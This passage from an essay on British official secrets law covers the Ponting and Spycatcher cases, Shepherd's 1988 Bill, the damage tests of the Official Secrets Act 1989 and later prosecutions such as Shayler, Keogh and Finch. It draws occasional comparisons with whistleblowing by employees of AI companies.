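Ponting's acquittal did not change the law. English juries give no reasons, and the prosecution could not appeal. Havers said the next day that the verdict had set no precedent and that he agreed with the judge's definition of the law. Another official who sent papers to an MP a month later could have faced the same charge and the same direction to the jury, which might have convicted.

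Nobody can tell from the verdict what the jurors believed. They may have accepted Ponting's view of the state's interests, or equally may have thought him guilty in law but refused to send him to prison for exposing misleading statements. A general verdict of not guilty cannot establish that civil servants owe their first duty to Parliament, although some MPs took the acquittal as a ruling to that effect.

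The Spectator (1985) argued that the jury had acted politically. It objected that people need law to protect them from the whims of the powerful, and that a jury that decides by its likes and dislikes offers no such protection. The warning is fair, because a jury that acquits from sympathy might convict an unpopular defendant from dislike. But much of the fault lay with section 2, which gave jurors no lawful way to consider whether the leak had done any harm. Jurors who thought harm mattered could only disregard the judge. A damage test would have let them consider it openly.

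Ponting's acquittal showed that prosecutors could not rely on a conviction in such a case, even with a full admission and a judge who favoured the prosecution. Richard Shepherd, a Conservative MP, later said that the government had stopped using section 2 because it had no confidence that juries would share its view. FECL's *Official Secrets in the UK* (1992), a short history in a European civil liberties newsletter, reports that ministers avoided such prosecutions after Ponting and turned to the civil law. Prosecutors who expect to lose may not bring the next case, even though Ponting's acquittal and those in the *Sunday Telegraph* case are thin evidence about juries in general. No jury considered Tisdall's case, because she pleaded guilty.

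### Spycatcher and the rule about harm

The government's dispute with Peter Wright began before this change of approach was clear. Wright was living in Australia, where he could not be prosecuted under section 2, and planned to publish his memoirs, *Spycatcher*, there. In 1985 the government sued in New South Wales for breach of confidence, a civil wrong that courts can restrain with an injunction. Wright and his publisher undertook not to publish until the court ruled. The government refused to tell them which parts of the book, if any, contained information damaging to national security, according to a European Commission of Human Rights decision on the website Lexploria.

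Ministers refused to discuss particular pages because they argued that an intelligence officer owed the Crown a lifelong duty of confidence covering everything learned in the job. This was another blanket rule, this time in civil law. Julian Amery, a Conservative MP who had taken part in covert operations, said the old convention had been for authors to submit their manuscripts and negotiate changes. He also said that Wright's lawyer had described Wright as willing to show the text.

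The government's past conduct weakened its position. In 1981 the journalist Chapman Pincher had published *Their Trade is Treachery*, which contained much of the same information, and Rees told MPs that it came from the same source. David Owen, a former Foreign Secretary, said the government had examined the page proofs before publication and decided not to seek an injunction.

In June 1986 *The Observer* and *The Guardian* published short articles about the contents of Wright's book, and the government obtained temporary injunctions in England against both newspapers. An American publisher published *Spycatcher* in July 1987. British readers could buy it abroad, but the House of Lords kept the injunctions in force that summer by three votes to two. *The Independent* reported that Lord Templeman, in the majority, stressed the judges' duty to prevent harm to the security service. By January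 1988 the book had sold about half a million copies in the United States, and several MPs said the government was responsible for the publicity.

The Lords gave their final ruling in October 1988, reported as *Attorney General v Observer Ltd* and, by the ICLR, as *Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers Ltd (No 2)*. The ruling requires the Crown, unlike most private claimants, to show damage to the public interest. The judges refused a permanent injunction because *Spycatcher* was freely available outside Britain and further reports of it in British newspapers would do no additional damage. They still regarded Wright as having broken a lifelong duty. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* that keeping the temporary injunctions after the book's publication in America had violated freedom of expression.

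That rule leaves a company suing under an NDA in a better position than the British government. The company can object to a former employee's whole manuscript without identifying any damaging page, because disclosure itself breaches the contract. Publication elsewhere would still weaken its claim, since a court can do little to protect information that is already public.

### Richard Shepherd's Bill of January 1988

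Shepherd won first place in the ballot that lets ordinary MPs introduce legislation, and in October 1987 he presented a Bill to replace section 2. Hansard (1987) lists sponsors from several parties, including Rees, Owen and Jonathan Aitken, whom the state had prosecuted over the *Sunday Telegraph* documents before he became an MP.

Under the Bill, disclosing information about defence, foreign relations, security or intelligence would be a crime only if it was likely to cause serious injury to the nation's interests or endanger a British citizen. The Bill also covered information useful to criminals and some personal details that people had given the government. A minister would still certify that a leak met the serious injury test, but a defendant could challenge the certificate before senior judges of the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council. Shepherd regretted not leaving the question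 of serious injury to the jury.

The 1979 Bill had protected information that companies and nationalised industries supplied to the government. Shepherd left this category out because it would have covered a vast amount of material about pollution, pesticides, medicines and the safety of consumer products.

Clause 7 created a public interest defence with several conditions:

- The disclosure had to concern crime, fraud, abuse of authority, neglect of official duty or other misconduct, and it had to be serious enough to justify breaking confidence.
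- The defendant needed reasonable grounds for believing that the misconduct existed, so suspicion was not enough.
- A civil servant or government contractor must first have taken all reasonable steps through internal procedures. Journalists did not have to meet this condition.

Disagreement with government policy would not count. Shepherd took the idea from the civil law of confidence, in which judges had long held that nobody has to keep serious wrongdoing secret. A separate defence covered information that was already public.

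An MP asked whether Ponting's prosecution would have succeeded under the Bill, and Shepherd declined to say. The clause 7 defence might not have helped, because Havers had told the Commons that Ponting did not follow the recognised procedure for raising a complaint. But sending the documents to Dalyell would not have been an offence under the Bill if it was unlikely to cause serious injury, so Ponting might not have needed a defence.

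The debate also produced an example much closer to AI safety than the spy cases. Roy Hattersley, speaking for Labour, described newly released Cabinet papers about the 1957 accident at the Windscale nuclear site. He said ministers had concealed the accident's cause and the Atomic Energy Authority's inability to ensure that it would not happen again. He argued that any civil servant who warned people living nearby would have faced prosecution under section 2. Shepherd's defence might have protected such a warning if it exposed neglect. It would have been less useful to an official who knew of a serious danger but could not point to anyone's misconduct. An employee who finds a hazard in an AI model is likely to be in a similar position.

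Hurd agreed in the debate that section 2 was "too wide and too weak", but asked MPs to wait for a government White Paper in June. Very unusually for a private member's Bill, the government issued a three-line whip, the strictest instruction to its MPs on how to vote. On 15 January 1988 the Commons rejected the Bill by 271 votes to 234, a margin of 37, although the government had a majority of more than 100.

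### How far the cases caused the 1989 reform

Governments had wanted to replace section 2 long before Tisdall went to *The Guardian*, though people often credit these cases with bringing it down. The Conservatives had accepted the Franks scheme in principle in 1973, and each party had since tried to replace the section. When Hurd presented the new White Paper to MPs in July 1988, he said there had been clear discontent with the section for at least twenty years (Hansard, 1988).

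This record shows that ministers did not get the idea from the cases, but it does not explain why they acted in 1988 after doing nothing for most of the decade. Tisdall's conviction was clearly not enough to prompt legislation, because Havers ruled it out two weeks after her sentence. Ponting's acquittal did not bring an immediate change either. According to Hurd, the government's review began in April 1987, more than two years after that verdict and during the *Spycatcher* litigation.

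The dates also rule out Shepherd's Bill as the origin of the review, since he did not present it until October 1987. But the Bill may well have forced the government to commit itself in public. Hurd promised the White Paper on 15 December, a month before the debate on the Bill, and told MPs that Shepherd had secured assurances from the government.

The best evidence that Ponting's case mattered is Hurd's statement that a new law had to be enforceable and "command the confidence of juries". He also complained that governments were finding it harder to protect the small amount of information that really needed protection. The cases probably explain the timing of the reform and its emphasis on enforcement better than they explain the decision to narrow the law, which both parties had long accepted. By 1988 ministers wanted a narrower offence partly because they expected it to produce convictions.

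## The 1989 Act and its tests of damage

In June 1988 the government published a White Paper (Cm 408) on replacing section 2. It proposed punishing people only for disclosing a limited range of information, and only when they knew, or had good reason to know, that this was likely to harm the public interest. Parliament enacted most of the plan as the Official Secrets Act 1989, which came into force on 1 March 1990. For most kinds of leak, a jury decides whether the disclosure was damaging. But intelligence staff still face a blanket rule, as does anyone who knowingly passes on material from an official phone tap.

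### What left the criminal law

In White Paper passages that the Law Commission quotes, ministers conceded that prosecutors already left trivial leaks alone, but found it "objectionable in principle" for the criminal law to cover such leaks. They also thought that section 2's reputation for suppressing harmless discussion had obscured its proper use against harmful leaks. They wrote that enforcing discipline among Crown servants was "not a matter for the criminal law".

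Hurd, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that this change would remove criminal protection from economic information, from Cabinet documents and ministers' letters in general, and from information that firms and private individuals had given the government in confidence (Hansard, 1988). A leaked Cabinet paper on housing, "however controversial", would no longer be a matter for the police. When he introduced the Bill that December, Hurd added Budget preparations and policy papers on education, health and social security to the list (Hansard, *Official Secrets Bill*). Receiving a leak also stopped being a crime in itself. Stevens notes that the retired prison governor who wrote about a condemned man and the probate clerk who leaked details of wills would have committed no offence under the new Act.

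The Act protects information according to its subject, so a Cabinet paper about a military operation is still protected while one about housing is not. Stevens notes that some economic information can also be protected, if Britain has shared it in confidence with another state and it bears on international relations.

Hattersley, for Labour, objected that the Bill would not make one more document available to the public. He was right, and Hurd agreed that it was not a freedom of information Bill. But the worst likely consequence for an official who leaked the housing paper changed from prison to dismissal.

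### From "serious injury" to lists of specific harms

The White Paper dropped the minister's certificate on which Franks and the 1979 Bill had relied, and with it their general test of serious injury to the nation. Earl Ferrers, a Home Office minister, told the Lords that under the earlier schemes only a minister would have had to interpret the words "serious injury", and that they were too vague for a prosecutor to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt (Hansard, 1988). The government therefore wrote a separate list of harms for each subject.

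Ferrers denied that this lowered the threshold. He had a fair case on defence, since the listed harms include deaths, injuries and "serious damage" to equipment. His denial is less convincing for intelligence, where any damage to the work of the services meets the test and, as the Law Commission observes, the Act does not define damage further.

Ministers narrowed several tests between the White Paper and the Bill. They dropped a proposal to punish disclosures that might prejudice Britain's dealings with another government. They also dropped an offence of disclosing information "likely to be useful" to criminals. That phrase went back to Franks, and the Guild of British Newspaper Editors had called it too vague. Hurd said the government had never meant to cover general information that might conceivably help someone commit an offence, where the chain of circumstance was "too long and too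 uncertain" for the criminal law. Prosecutors would instead have to show that a disclosure had resulted in an offence or was likely to.

The table sets out the main offences as Parliament wrote them. "Officials" means present and former Crown servants and government contractors. For each offence, the prosecutor must also prove that the disclosure lacked lawful authority.

| Section | Information | Whom it binds | What counts as damaging | Who must prove what |
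|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1(1) | Security and intelligence | Present and former intelligence staff, and notified persons | No damage needed | Prosecutor: the disclosure and its subject. Defendant: no reason to know that it concerned security or intelligence |
| 1(3) | Security and intelligence | Other officials | Damage to the work of the services, whether actual, likely or shown by the class test | Prosecutor: subject and damage. Defendant: no reason to know of one or the other |
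| 2 | Defence | Officials | Harm to the forces' capability, death or injury of their members, serious damage to their equipment, danger to British interests or citizens abroad, or serious obstruction of those interests; actual or likely | As for section 1(3) |
| 3 | International relations, and confidences from other states or international organisations | Officials | Danger to British interests or citizens abroad, or serious obstruction of those interests; actual or likely | As for section 1(3), but confidential status may be enough to show likely harm |
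| 4(2) | Information that leads to crime or escape from custody, or impedes policing | Officials | One of those results, actual or likely | Prosecutor: the result or its likelihood. Defendant: no reason to expect it |
| 4(3) | Material from interception and other warrants | Officials | No damage needed | Prosecutor: the kind of material. Defendant: no reason to know that it was of that kind |
| 5 | Anything in the rows above that an official leaked or entrusted in confidence | Anyone else who holds it | As in sections 1(3), 2 and 3; no separate test for section 4 material | Prosecutor: damage where required, and that the defendant knew or had reason to know the relevant facts |
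| 6 | Security, defence or foreign relations information that Britain shared in confidence and that leaked abroad | Anyone not already covered | As in sections 1(3), 2 and 3 | Prosecutor: damage, and that the defendant knew or had reason to know of it and of the leak |

The last column shows that the Act treats officials and outsiders very differently. Parliament assumed that officials know which disclosures are harmful, so it required any official who claimed not to know to prove it. Ferrers openly described this as reversing the burden of proof. The Court of Appeal later lightened that burden on human rights grounds.

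### Actual damage, likely damage and the class test

Suppose a Home Office official who does not work closely with MI5 leaks an old report naming one of its informants, who has since died. Under section 1(4), a prosecutor has three ways to show that the leak was damaging, each easier than the one before.

The prosecutor might prove actual damage, perhaps by showing that another informant read the report and stopped talking to MI5. This requires evidence that the damage occurred and that the disclosure caused it. Section 1(4) also covers information "such that its unauthorised disclosure would be likely to cause" damage. Under this test, the prosecutor does not have to prove that any damage occurred, and the jury considers what disclosing this report was likely to do. The defence can still rely on the specific facts, above all that the informant is dead and can no longer be harmed.

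Under the class test, the prosecutor can leave out most of those details and show only that the report belongs to a class of information, such as reports identifying informants, whose disclosure would be likely to damage the services' work. An MI5 witness could explain in general terms why naming informants deters others from informing, without discussing the informant in this case.

The White Paper justified the class test with an objection the Home Secretary had raised against narrower laws in 1973, that proving harm in open court can reveal more than the leak did. Ministers wanted convictions to be possible even when the subject was too secret to discuss in court. The class test would make the arguments before the jury "less specific", and it needs no minister's certificate.

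Choosing the class is difficult, and the Act has no rule for it. The defence in the example would argue that the proper class is reports naming dead informants in closed cases, and a jury might well find their disclosure harmless. The prosecution would prefer a class as wide as "operational reports". A wider class brings the offence closer to a blanket rule. This is probably why Parliament allowed the class test only for intelligence material and left it out of the sections on defence and foreign relations.

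Section 5 applies the intelligence test to newspapers too, so Stevens thought an editor who reprinted passages of *Spycatcher* might commit an offence even though the book was on sale around the world. The passages would still belong to a damaging class, whether or not reprinting them could do any more harm. That is a natural reading of the words, though the defence could again propose a narrower class, namely information that everybody already has. Stevens also thought that a civil court would then have to ban publication permanently. That follows less easily, because the Act did not amend the law of confidence.

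### Confidences from other governments

The White Paper's proposals would have made it an offence to disclose anything that another government or an international organisation had supplied in confidence, with no need to prove harm. Ministers thought that every such leak weakened Britain's standing and made others less willing to share information. In the Lords, Labour's Lord Elwyn-Jones called it unacceptable to protect information "merely because of its source". He pointed out that the proposal covered papers from the European Community, the World Health Organisation and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organisation.

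Conservative MPs objected as well, and the government added a harm test to the Bill. But section 3(3) made the test easier to meet by providing that a document's confidentiality, nature or contents "may be sufficient" to show that disclosing it would be likely to endanger British interests abroad. A document is confidential while the terms on which Britain obtained it require secrecy, or while the circumstances make it reasonable for the supplier to expect secrecy.

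If an official leaked another country's confidential comments on meat labelling, the contents would threaten nobody, but the prosecutor could argue that the country would be less frank with Britain in future and that this endangered British interests. Hurd stressed that the jury could reject this argument, and that a breach of confidence would not be enough for a conviction unless British interests had been at risk. Hattersley expected convictions to be almost automatic, because a prosecutor could always say that a leak had unnerved an ally.

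The wording supports Hurd, since "may" leaves the jury free to acquit. But prosecutors can still make the argument about any confidential document, and it is hard to disprove because the harm is that foreign officials might later withhold information. As with the "irreparable injury" clause in xAI's agreement, the breach itself takes the place of evidence of harm, although a prosecutor using section 3(3) still has to persuade a jury.

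### The blanket rule for intelligence staff

Members of the security and intelligence services commit an offence under section 1(1) if they disclose, without lawful authority, anything about security or intelligence that they learned through the job. The duty lasts for life. Section 1(2) extends it to statements that purport to be such disclosures, so a retired officer who invents a story about an operation can be guilty.

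The White Paper gave two reasons for not requiring proof of damage. People who join the services know they are accepting "a special and inescapable duty of secrecy". Their disclosures are also more credible than the same words from anyone else, and weaken public confidence that the services can do secret work loyally. In *R v Shayler* (2001), a case about a former MI5 officer, the Court of Appeal listed further reasons, including the need for colleagues to speak freely to one another.

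Neither of the White Paper's reasons shows that every disclosure is harmful. The duty of secrecy explains why an officer who talks has done wrong, but the same White Paper left breaches of duty to the disciplinary system. An officer's credibility can add to the harm only if the story is already damaging. Hattersley said that disclosing the canteen menu at MI5's offices in Curzon Street would be a crime. Hurd replied that the idea of a jury deciding on a menu was absurd. His reply amounts to saying that nobody would prosecute, and the Franks Committee had criticised section 2 for depending on that kind of restraint.

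The more serious complaint was that section 1(1) also protects wrongdoing. Shepherd cited a claim that British agents had put limpet mines on Jewish refugees' boats bound for what became Israel, and thought the public should be able to learn of such things. Hurd pointed to the staff counsellor, a post created in November 1987. Intelligence staff could take their worries to the counsellor without going through their superiors. The counsellor could then go to the Cabinet Secretary and, if necessary, ministers, so staff had a real outlet, though only within government.

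The rule also binds people outside the services whom a minister has notified in writing. A notice lasts five years, and the minister can renew it. Hurd gave the example of civil servants in his own private office, who knew more about the services than many of their members. He promised that ministers would notify people individually and never after the event. Dalyell, the MP who had received Ponting's papers, asked whether notification could depend on the material disclosed instead of the person's job. According to Hansard (1988), a junior minister answered that disclosures by officials working closely with the services were harmful for the same reason as those by members.

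Stevens expected the narrower Act to produce more prosecutions of intelligence staff. In 1985, soon after Ponting's acquittal, the Attorney General chose not to prosecute Cathy Massiter, a former MI5 officer who had supplied information for the television programme *MI5's Official Secrets*. Stevens argued that she would plainly be guilty under the new Act, and that an Attorney General could answer critics by pointing out how little the law now covered. Hattersley similarly said that section 2 had become so discredited that it had lost much of its force, and that the government was replacing it with a law it could use.

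### Crime and phone taps

Section 4 covers two kinds of information, and only one has a harm test. For information whose disclosure leads to a crime or an escape, or hinders the police, the harm is part of the definition. A prosecutor who shows that leaking a patrol schedule was likely to result in a burglary has therefore also shown the harm.

The Act requires no proof of damage for material from phone taps and other action under a warrant. Ministers thought the harm in disclosing it was self-evident, and the White Paper, in a passage that Elwyn-Jones read to the Lords, said a specific test was unnecessary. Parliament therefore decided the question of harm for the whole category, and juries do not consider it in individual cases.

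Hattersley tested it with the case of a man who learns from a security officer that the state is tapping his telephone. Hurd confirmed that the man would commit an offence by disclosing this, although someone who merely believed his phone was tapped could tell any newspaper. The law therefore restricts people with good evidence more than people with only a suspicion. Hattersley then imagined that the state had tapped the man by mistake when it meant to listen to a neighbour, and even then the man could not publicise it.

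### Journalists and other recipients

Ministers thought that a newspaper could do as much harm as an official by publishing the same secret, so they kept criminal liability for people outside government. They did accept that outsiders could not be expected to know which disclosures were dangerous. To convict a journalist under section 5 for publishing a leaked defence paper, the prosecutor has to prove that:

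- the paper is about defence and reached the journalist through an official's unauthorised disclosure, or through a confidence that an official had placed in someone
- the journalist knew this or had reasonable cause to believe it
- publication was damaging by the test in section 2
- the journalist knew or had reasonable cause to believe that it would be.

Because "reasonable cause to believe" is enough, a reporter who honestly thought a story harmless can still be guilty if the facts suggested it would be damaging. Even so, the prosecution must prove far more than it did under section 2 of the 1911 Act.

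The protection has gaps. The prosecution need not prove damage if the material came from a phone tap or from spying under the older espionage law. Hattersley also warned that an editor who discussed a retired intelligence officer's memoirs with the officer could be an accessory to the officer's offence under section 1(1), which requires no damage. Seven newspapers intervened in the *Shayler* case partly because they feared that their staff could be charged as parties to the crime. Parliament seems to have left an opposite gap by accident, because section 5 does not appear to cover anyone who repeats a leak from a notified person who is neither a Crown servant nor a contractor. The Law Commission could find no explanation for this omission.

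Section 6 made it an offence to publish in Britain a secret that Britain had shared with a foreign government and a foreign official had then leaked. Hurd told MPs, in the July debate recorded in Hansard, that the change was one of the few points where the government was strengthening the law, and that joint work against terrorism depended on it. The prosecutor must prove damage and knowledge, and publication is not an offence if the foreign government has authorised it.

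### Who can authorise a disclosure

All these offences require that the speaker lacked lawful authority, which section 7 defines differently for different people. A serving Crown servant has authority only when acting "in accordance with his official duty". A contractor may disclose whatever an official has authorised, and whatever the work requires unless an official has restricted it. Everyone else, including former intelligence officers, may disclose information to a Crown servant for the purposes of that servant's functions, or to someone else with official permission.

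A retired MI5 officer can therefore report a crime to the police without permission. The officer would need permission to tell a journalist, or an MP who is not a minister, because neither is a Crown servant. Such permission is possible in theory, but in *Shayler* the Court of Appeal doubted whether Shayler would ever have received it for his disclosures to the press.

The Act does not define official duty, much as the 1911 Act did not define authorisation. Parliament added a defence for someone who believed a disclosure was authorised and had no reasonable cause to think otherwise, which should help a press officer who misunderstands an instruction. It also named ministers as Crown servants, so the Act plainly covers them. But Stevens expected them to remain immune in practice for all but the most serious leaks, because British political journalism depended on their briefings.

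### The defences that Parliament rejected

MPs and peers proposed several amendments to give defendants a public interest defence, and the government defeated all of them. It argued mainly that the tests of damage already covered the public interest. In its view, Parliament was establishing that knowingly endangering soldiers or citizens abroad was against the public interest, and defendants could argue that they had not done this. But the government said they should not be able to admit the damage and then claim to have "divined a different public interest" that justified it. Hurd compared such defendants to a robber who gives the money to a good cause but is still a robber. The White Paper also argued that the criminal law generally ignores motive and that a broad defence would make a clear law uncertain.

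David Steel, the former Liberal leader, raised a case that this leaves out: a disclosure might cause harm, but the public interest in knowing might outweigh it. A test of damage doesn't address that case, because the jury considers only whether there was harm, not whether it was justified. The comparison with robbery also fails here. The robber does harm and good by separate acts, but when an official exposes a dangerous blunder, the same disclosure causes the harm and warns the public.

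Stevens answered the point about motive by proposing an objective test, under which the court would consider what the disclosure revealed, not what the defendant had hoped to achieve. English juries already did something similar in obscenity trials, where they could find that a book tended to corrupt its readers but acquit because publication was for the public good. Elwyn-Jones, like Shepherd, pointed to the civil law of confidence. Hurd's worry about certainty is harder to dismiss, because an official deciding whether to speak would have to guess how a jury would weigh the public interest against the harm, though officials already have to guess what a jury will consider damaging.

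The 1911 Act had referred to a duty "in the interest of the State". Aitken, the former *Sunday Telegraph* defendant, told MPs that Winston Churchill had relied on these words when civil servants briefed him on how poorly prepared Britain's defences were. Hurd replied that no judge had ever accepted them as a general public interest defence. He was probably right about the case law, but the new Act removed the argument altogether. Another MP, Alex Carlile, suggested that Hurd was relying on juries to acquit against the law. Hurd said that he was not inviting juries to do anything, but that they were a safeguard against trivial or vindictive prosecutions. Ponting's jury had acted as such a safeguard, and ministers had not welcomed its verdict.

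The government also refused a defence of prior publication, which would have protected anyone who repeated information already in print. Its reasons were stronger here. A senior official who confirms a rumour can do more harm than the rumour did, and a list of names and addresses compiled from many sources may be useful to terrorists even if no single source was. Hurd also thought that a front-page story could do damage that an article in an obscure foreign technical journal had not. Dalyell answered that Moscow subscribed to the technical journal that had published details of Zircon, a secret British satellite project, so the obscure article might be more harmful.

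Under the Act, a defendant may still argue that repeating published information did no further harm, and this is a sensible way to handle most such cases. The argument does not help where the Act requires no proof of damage, and its value is doubtful under the class test. Stevens accepted that an absolute defence might be undesirable, but regretted that earlier publication would not always count.

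### The 1989 tests applied to Ponting and Tisdall

The leaks by Ponting and Sarah Tisdall show how much depends on exactly which harms the Act covers. MPs asked about both cases in June 1988. Hattersley said Ponting would "certainly be convicted" under the new proposals, while Hurd thought the prosecution would face a higher hurdle than before. Steel suggested that nobody would have prosecuted Tisdall, and Hurd declined to speculate.

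Ponting was a Crown servant, and the two documents he sent to Dalyell about the sinking of the *General Belgrano* related to defence under section 2 because they concerned military operations. He had no lawful authority because sending them was not part of his official duty, and as a senior official he could hardly have claimed to believe it was.

The case would therefore have depended on whether the disclosure was damaging. MPs on both sides had accepted that he did not endanger national security, and Stevens notes that the events were two years old and no longer mattered to operations. The prosecution would have struggled to prove that disclosing the documents weakened the armed forces or put anyone in danger. Its better argument would have been that evidence of the ship sailing away from the British fleet endangered Britain's interests abroad by weakening its position in the continuing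 dispute with Argentina. Sections 2 and 3 both list that harm, but Hurd did not mention it when he told MPs that the prosecution would have to show damage to the nation's defence.

A jury would have had to distinguish harm to the country from embarrassment to ministers, with little guidance from the Act. Ponting would probably have been acquitted. Hattersley's prediction could have come true if the papers had contained intelligence material, because the prosecutor could have used the class test. If Ponting had lost on damage, he would have had no argument left, since exposing misleading statements to Parliament is no defence under the 1989 Act.

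Tisdall's two papers, one on the missiles' arrival date and the other on the plan for announcing it, need separate treatment. The date would count as military planning under section 2, even though the missiles were American and much of the section's definition of defence refers to Britain's own forces and weapons. It would probably also count as a matter of international relations.

The violence that the Attorney General had feared around the convoys fits the defence test poorly. Section 2 covers injuries to members of Britain's armed forces and danger to British citizens abroad, but not injuries to police officers or protesters in Berkshire. Disorder would count only if it hurt British troops or interfered with their work. He had also feared embarrassment with allies, which might count as endangering British interests abroad, though embarrassment alone seems too slight.

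A charge under section 4 would be more promising. Protesters who obstructed a convoy would be breaking the law, and the state prosecuted several of the Greenham Common women for obstruction and criminal damage. The prosecutor could say that publishing the date was likely to result in such offences. The ministry's change of plans would not defeat this charge, because it rests on likely harm. Tisdall could reply that the protesters would have come anyway, or that her case was exactly the long and uncertain chain of circumstance that Hurd had described. A conviction over the date seems more likely than not. Believing the leak harmless would help her only if she also had no reasonable cause to expect the offences.

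The announcement plan is the easier document to assess, because it might not relate to defence at all and it is hard to see whom its disclosure could have endangered. If Tisdall had copied only that, she would probably have lost her job but not gone to prison. *The Guardian* would have been safer still, because a prosecutor under section 5 would have had to prove what its journalists knew or had reason to know about the papers.

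## How the damage tests have worked since 1990

Few people have stood trial under the 1989 Act, so the evidence about its damage tests comes from a handful of cases. Ministers told MPs of two prosecutions in 1991, both successful, and one in 1992, according to Hansard (1994). A later answer, in Hansard (2000), listed three Official Secrets prosecutions between 1994 and 1998, with two convictions, but did not specify the Act. These partial figures suggest less than one case a year, compared with 14 cases under section 2 of the 1911 Act between 1979 and April 1984.

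Two of the best-known cases, those of David Shayler and Katharine Gun, did not involve a damage test because both defendants had worked for the intelligence services, which put them under the blanket rule.

### Shayler and the permission to speak

Shayler worked for MI5 from 1991 to 1996. In August 1997 *The Mail on Sunday* published an article under his name, along with several other articles based on what he had disclosed. The newspaper later handed back 29 documents, some marked Top Secret. Shayler left for France, and Britain failed to extradite him. He returned in August 2000 to face three charges. The House of Lords' *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002) records his lawyers' argument that he had wanted to expose illegal and inefficient work that sometimes put lives at risk.

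The trial judge ruled in advance that Shayler could not use this as a defence, and the Lords agreed in March 2002. They accepted that the Act restricted freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. But they thought the restriction was proportionate, because a former officer could still take concerns to the right Crown servants or ask the service for permission to tell the public. The Law Commission notes in its 2017 consultation paper that if the service refused, the officer could seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether an official decision was lawful.

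Lord Bingham's account of how the service should handle such a request made harm relevant again, because whoever decides must weigh "the harm (if any)" that the disclosure would do. He expected a refusal if the information might identify an agent, but thought the answer might be different if it was merely scandalous or embarrassing. In effect, the service applies a damage test before anyone speaks. This does not help an officer who publishes something harmless without asking first.

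Somebody who suspects the service of breaking the law has to ask the service for permission to say so, and then has to sue it. Butler, in *Official Secrecy and the Criminalisation of Unauthorised Disclosures*, doubts that judges would still consider this procedure sufficient in every case. The European Court of Human Rights has since protected some officials who went public as a last resort. In *Guja v Moldova* it ruled in favour of a press officer dismissed for revealing political interference in a prosecution, and in a later case it ruled in favour of a Romanian intelligence officer prosecuted for disclosing unlawful phone taps. Both rulings depended on the lack of any other effective way to put the wrongdoing right, so they do not show that Shayler would have won. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a set of notes for London criminal solicitors, records that a jury convicted him in November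 2002.

### Gun and the defence of necessity

Gun was a translator at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications. In 2003 she leaked an email in which American officials asked for help tapping the phones of some countries' UN diplomats, and it reached *The Observer*. GCHQ dismissed her, and prosecutors charged her under section 1 but offered no evidence when the case came to court in 2004, according to *32.1 Introduction*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press.

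Gun's lawyers had indicated that she would plead necessity, a defence developed by judges for people who break the law to prevent something worse. According to the Law Commission, the act must be needed to avoid an "inevitable and irreparable evil", go no further than is reasonably necessary, and cause harm that is not out of proportion to the harm avoided. The threat must also be identifiable and immediate. In *Shayler* the Lords had said that the defendant was nowhere near meeting this standard, and Gun's case ended before any judge had to decide whether she could meet it. A warning about a danger that might appear years later would almost certainly fail this test.

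Prosecutors did not have to prove that Gun's leak did any damage, so a damage test did not end the case. The case is therefore poor evidence that such tests make leaks hard to punish.

### Keogh, O'Connor and the burden of proof

David Keogh faced a damage test because prosecutors charged him under the sections on defence and international relations. He worked in a government communications centre in Whitehall, where he came across a confidential record of an exchange between Tony Blair and George W. Bush about Iraq. He copied it and gave it to Leo O'Connor, a researcher for an MP who opposed the war.

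The Act's wording required Keogh to prove that he neither knew nor had good reason to think that the leak would do damage, and the trial judge read it that way. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2007, because a jury could then have convicted Keogh despite having a reasonable doubt about what he knew. It held that if a defendant produces some evidence for this defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

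The judges did not think that placing this burden on prosecutors would make the Act unworkable. The Law Commission explains that prosecutors can succeed by proving that an official had reasonable cause to expect damage, which depends on the facts and not on what the official privately thought. The government also holds the official's service record, which helps to show what someone in that job should have understood. The court noted that Parliament had already placed the same burden on prosecutors in cases against journalists, where it is harder to meet.

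Despite the prosecution's heavier burden, the jury convicted Keogh that May of making damaging disclosures. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison and O'Connor to three. According to Index on Censorship's *Mixed message* (2007), the court discussed the memo's contents in private. The public therefore cannot judge whether the jury was right to find the leak damaging.

### The Foreign Office papers in Pasquill's case

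Derek Pasquill, a Foreign Office civil servant, leaked documents about the government's dealings with Islamist groups and about extraordinary rendition, the secret transfer of suspects between countries outside the normal legal process. *The Observer* and the *New Statesman* published stories based on the documents. Police arrested him in January 2006. Prosecutors charged him with making damaging disclosures in September 2007 but dropped the case in January 2008.

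Newspapers reported that the Foreign Office's own papers had ended the prosecution. The Guardian's *Civil servant who leaked rendition secrets goes free* (2008) said the case ended because senior figures in the department had privately admitted that the leaks did no harm. Gallagher (2008), in *End of secrets and lies?*, referred to an internal email. The prosecutors' explanation supports these reports. According to Glanville (2008), in *Britain*, they said the Foreign Office had given them material in December showing that officials' discussions undermined the claim of damage.

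Pasquill's case is the clearest example of a damage test protecting someone. Under section 2 of the 1911 Act, the emails would have been irrelevant, and under the 1979 Bill, a minister's certificate might have settled the question of harm before the defence could use them. But the protection came late, and Pasquill's solicitor complained that the department had held back the information for nearly two years while police investigated his client.

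It also protected him only from conviction. The Foreign Office kept him suspended for 31 months and dismissed him in August 2008, according to Personnel Today's *Foreign Office whistleblower cleared of Official Secrets Act breach claims unfair dismissal*.

Prosecutors dropped the case against Pasquill because they could not prove damage. His leaks influenced government policy, which suggests that the public benefited from them, but that benefit would not have been a defence if the same documents had also identified an informant. John Kampfner, the editor of the *New Statesman*, concluded that journalists now had a public interest defence in practice, which goes further than the case supports.

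### Proving damage behind closed doors

Simon Finch's trial in 2020 shows in much more detail how prosecutors prove damage. Finch had worked on sensitive Ministry of Defence programmes for more than twenty years, mostly for contractors. In October 2018, angry at how the police had treated his complaints, he emailed a six-page account of a missile system to eight addresses, including those of solicitors, charities and his MP's office. The system was in service, and the details were classified Secret or Top Secret.

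The Court of Appeal's *Solicitor General's Reference (Simon James Finch)* (2021) describes how an expert known as Witness A went through the document with the jury in a private session, picked out the secret passages and explained how each one damaged the national interest. There was no evidence that a hostile state had obtained the email, but the trial judge still found several harms: an enemy who obtained it could make the missile less effective and so endanger troops who relied on it, allies might trust Britain less, and the government had to pay for countermeasures. Most of this harm had not yet happened, and the defence test covers such harm only if it is likely.

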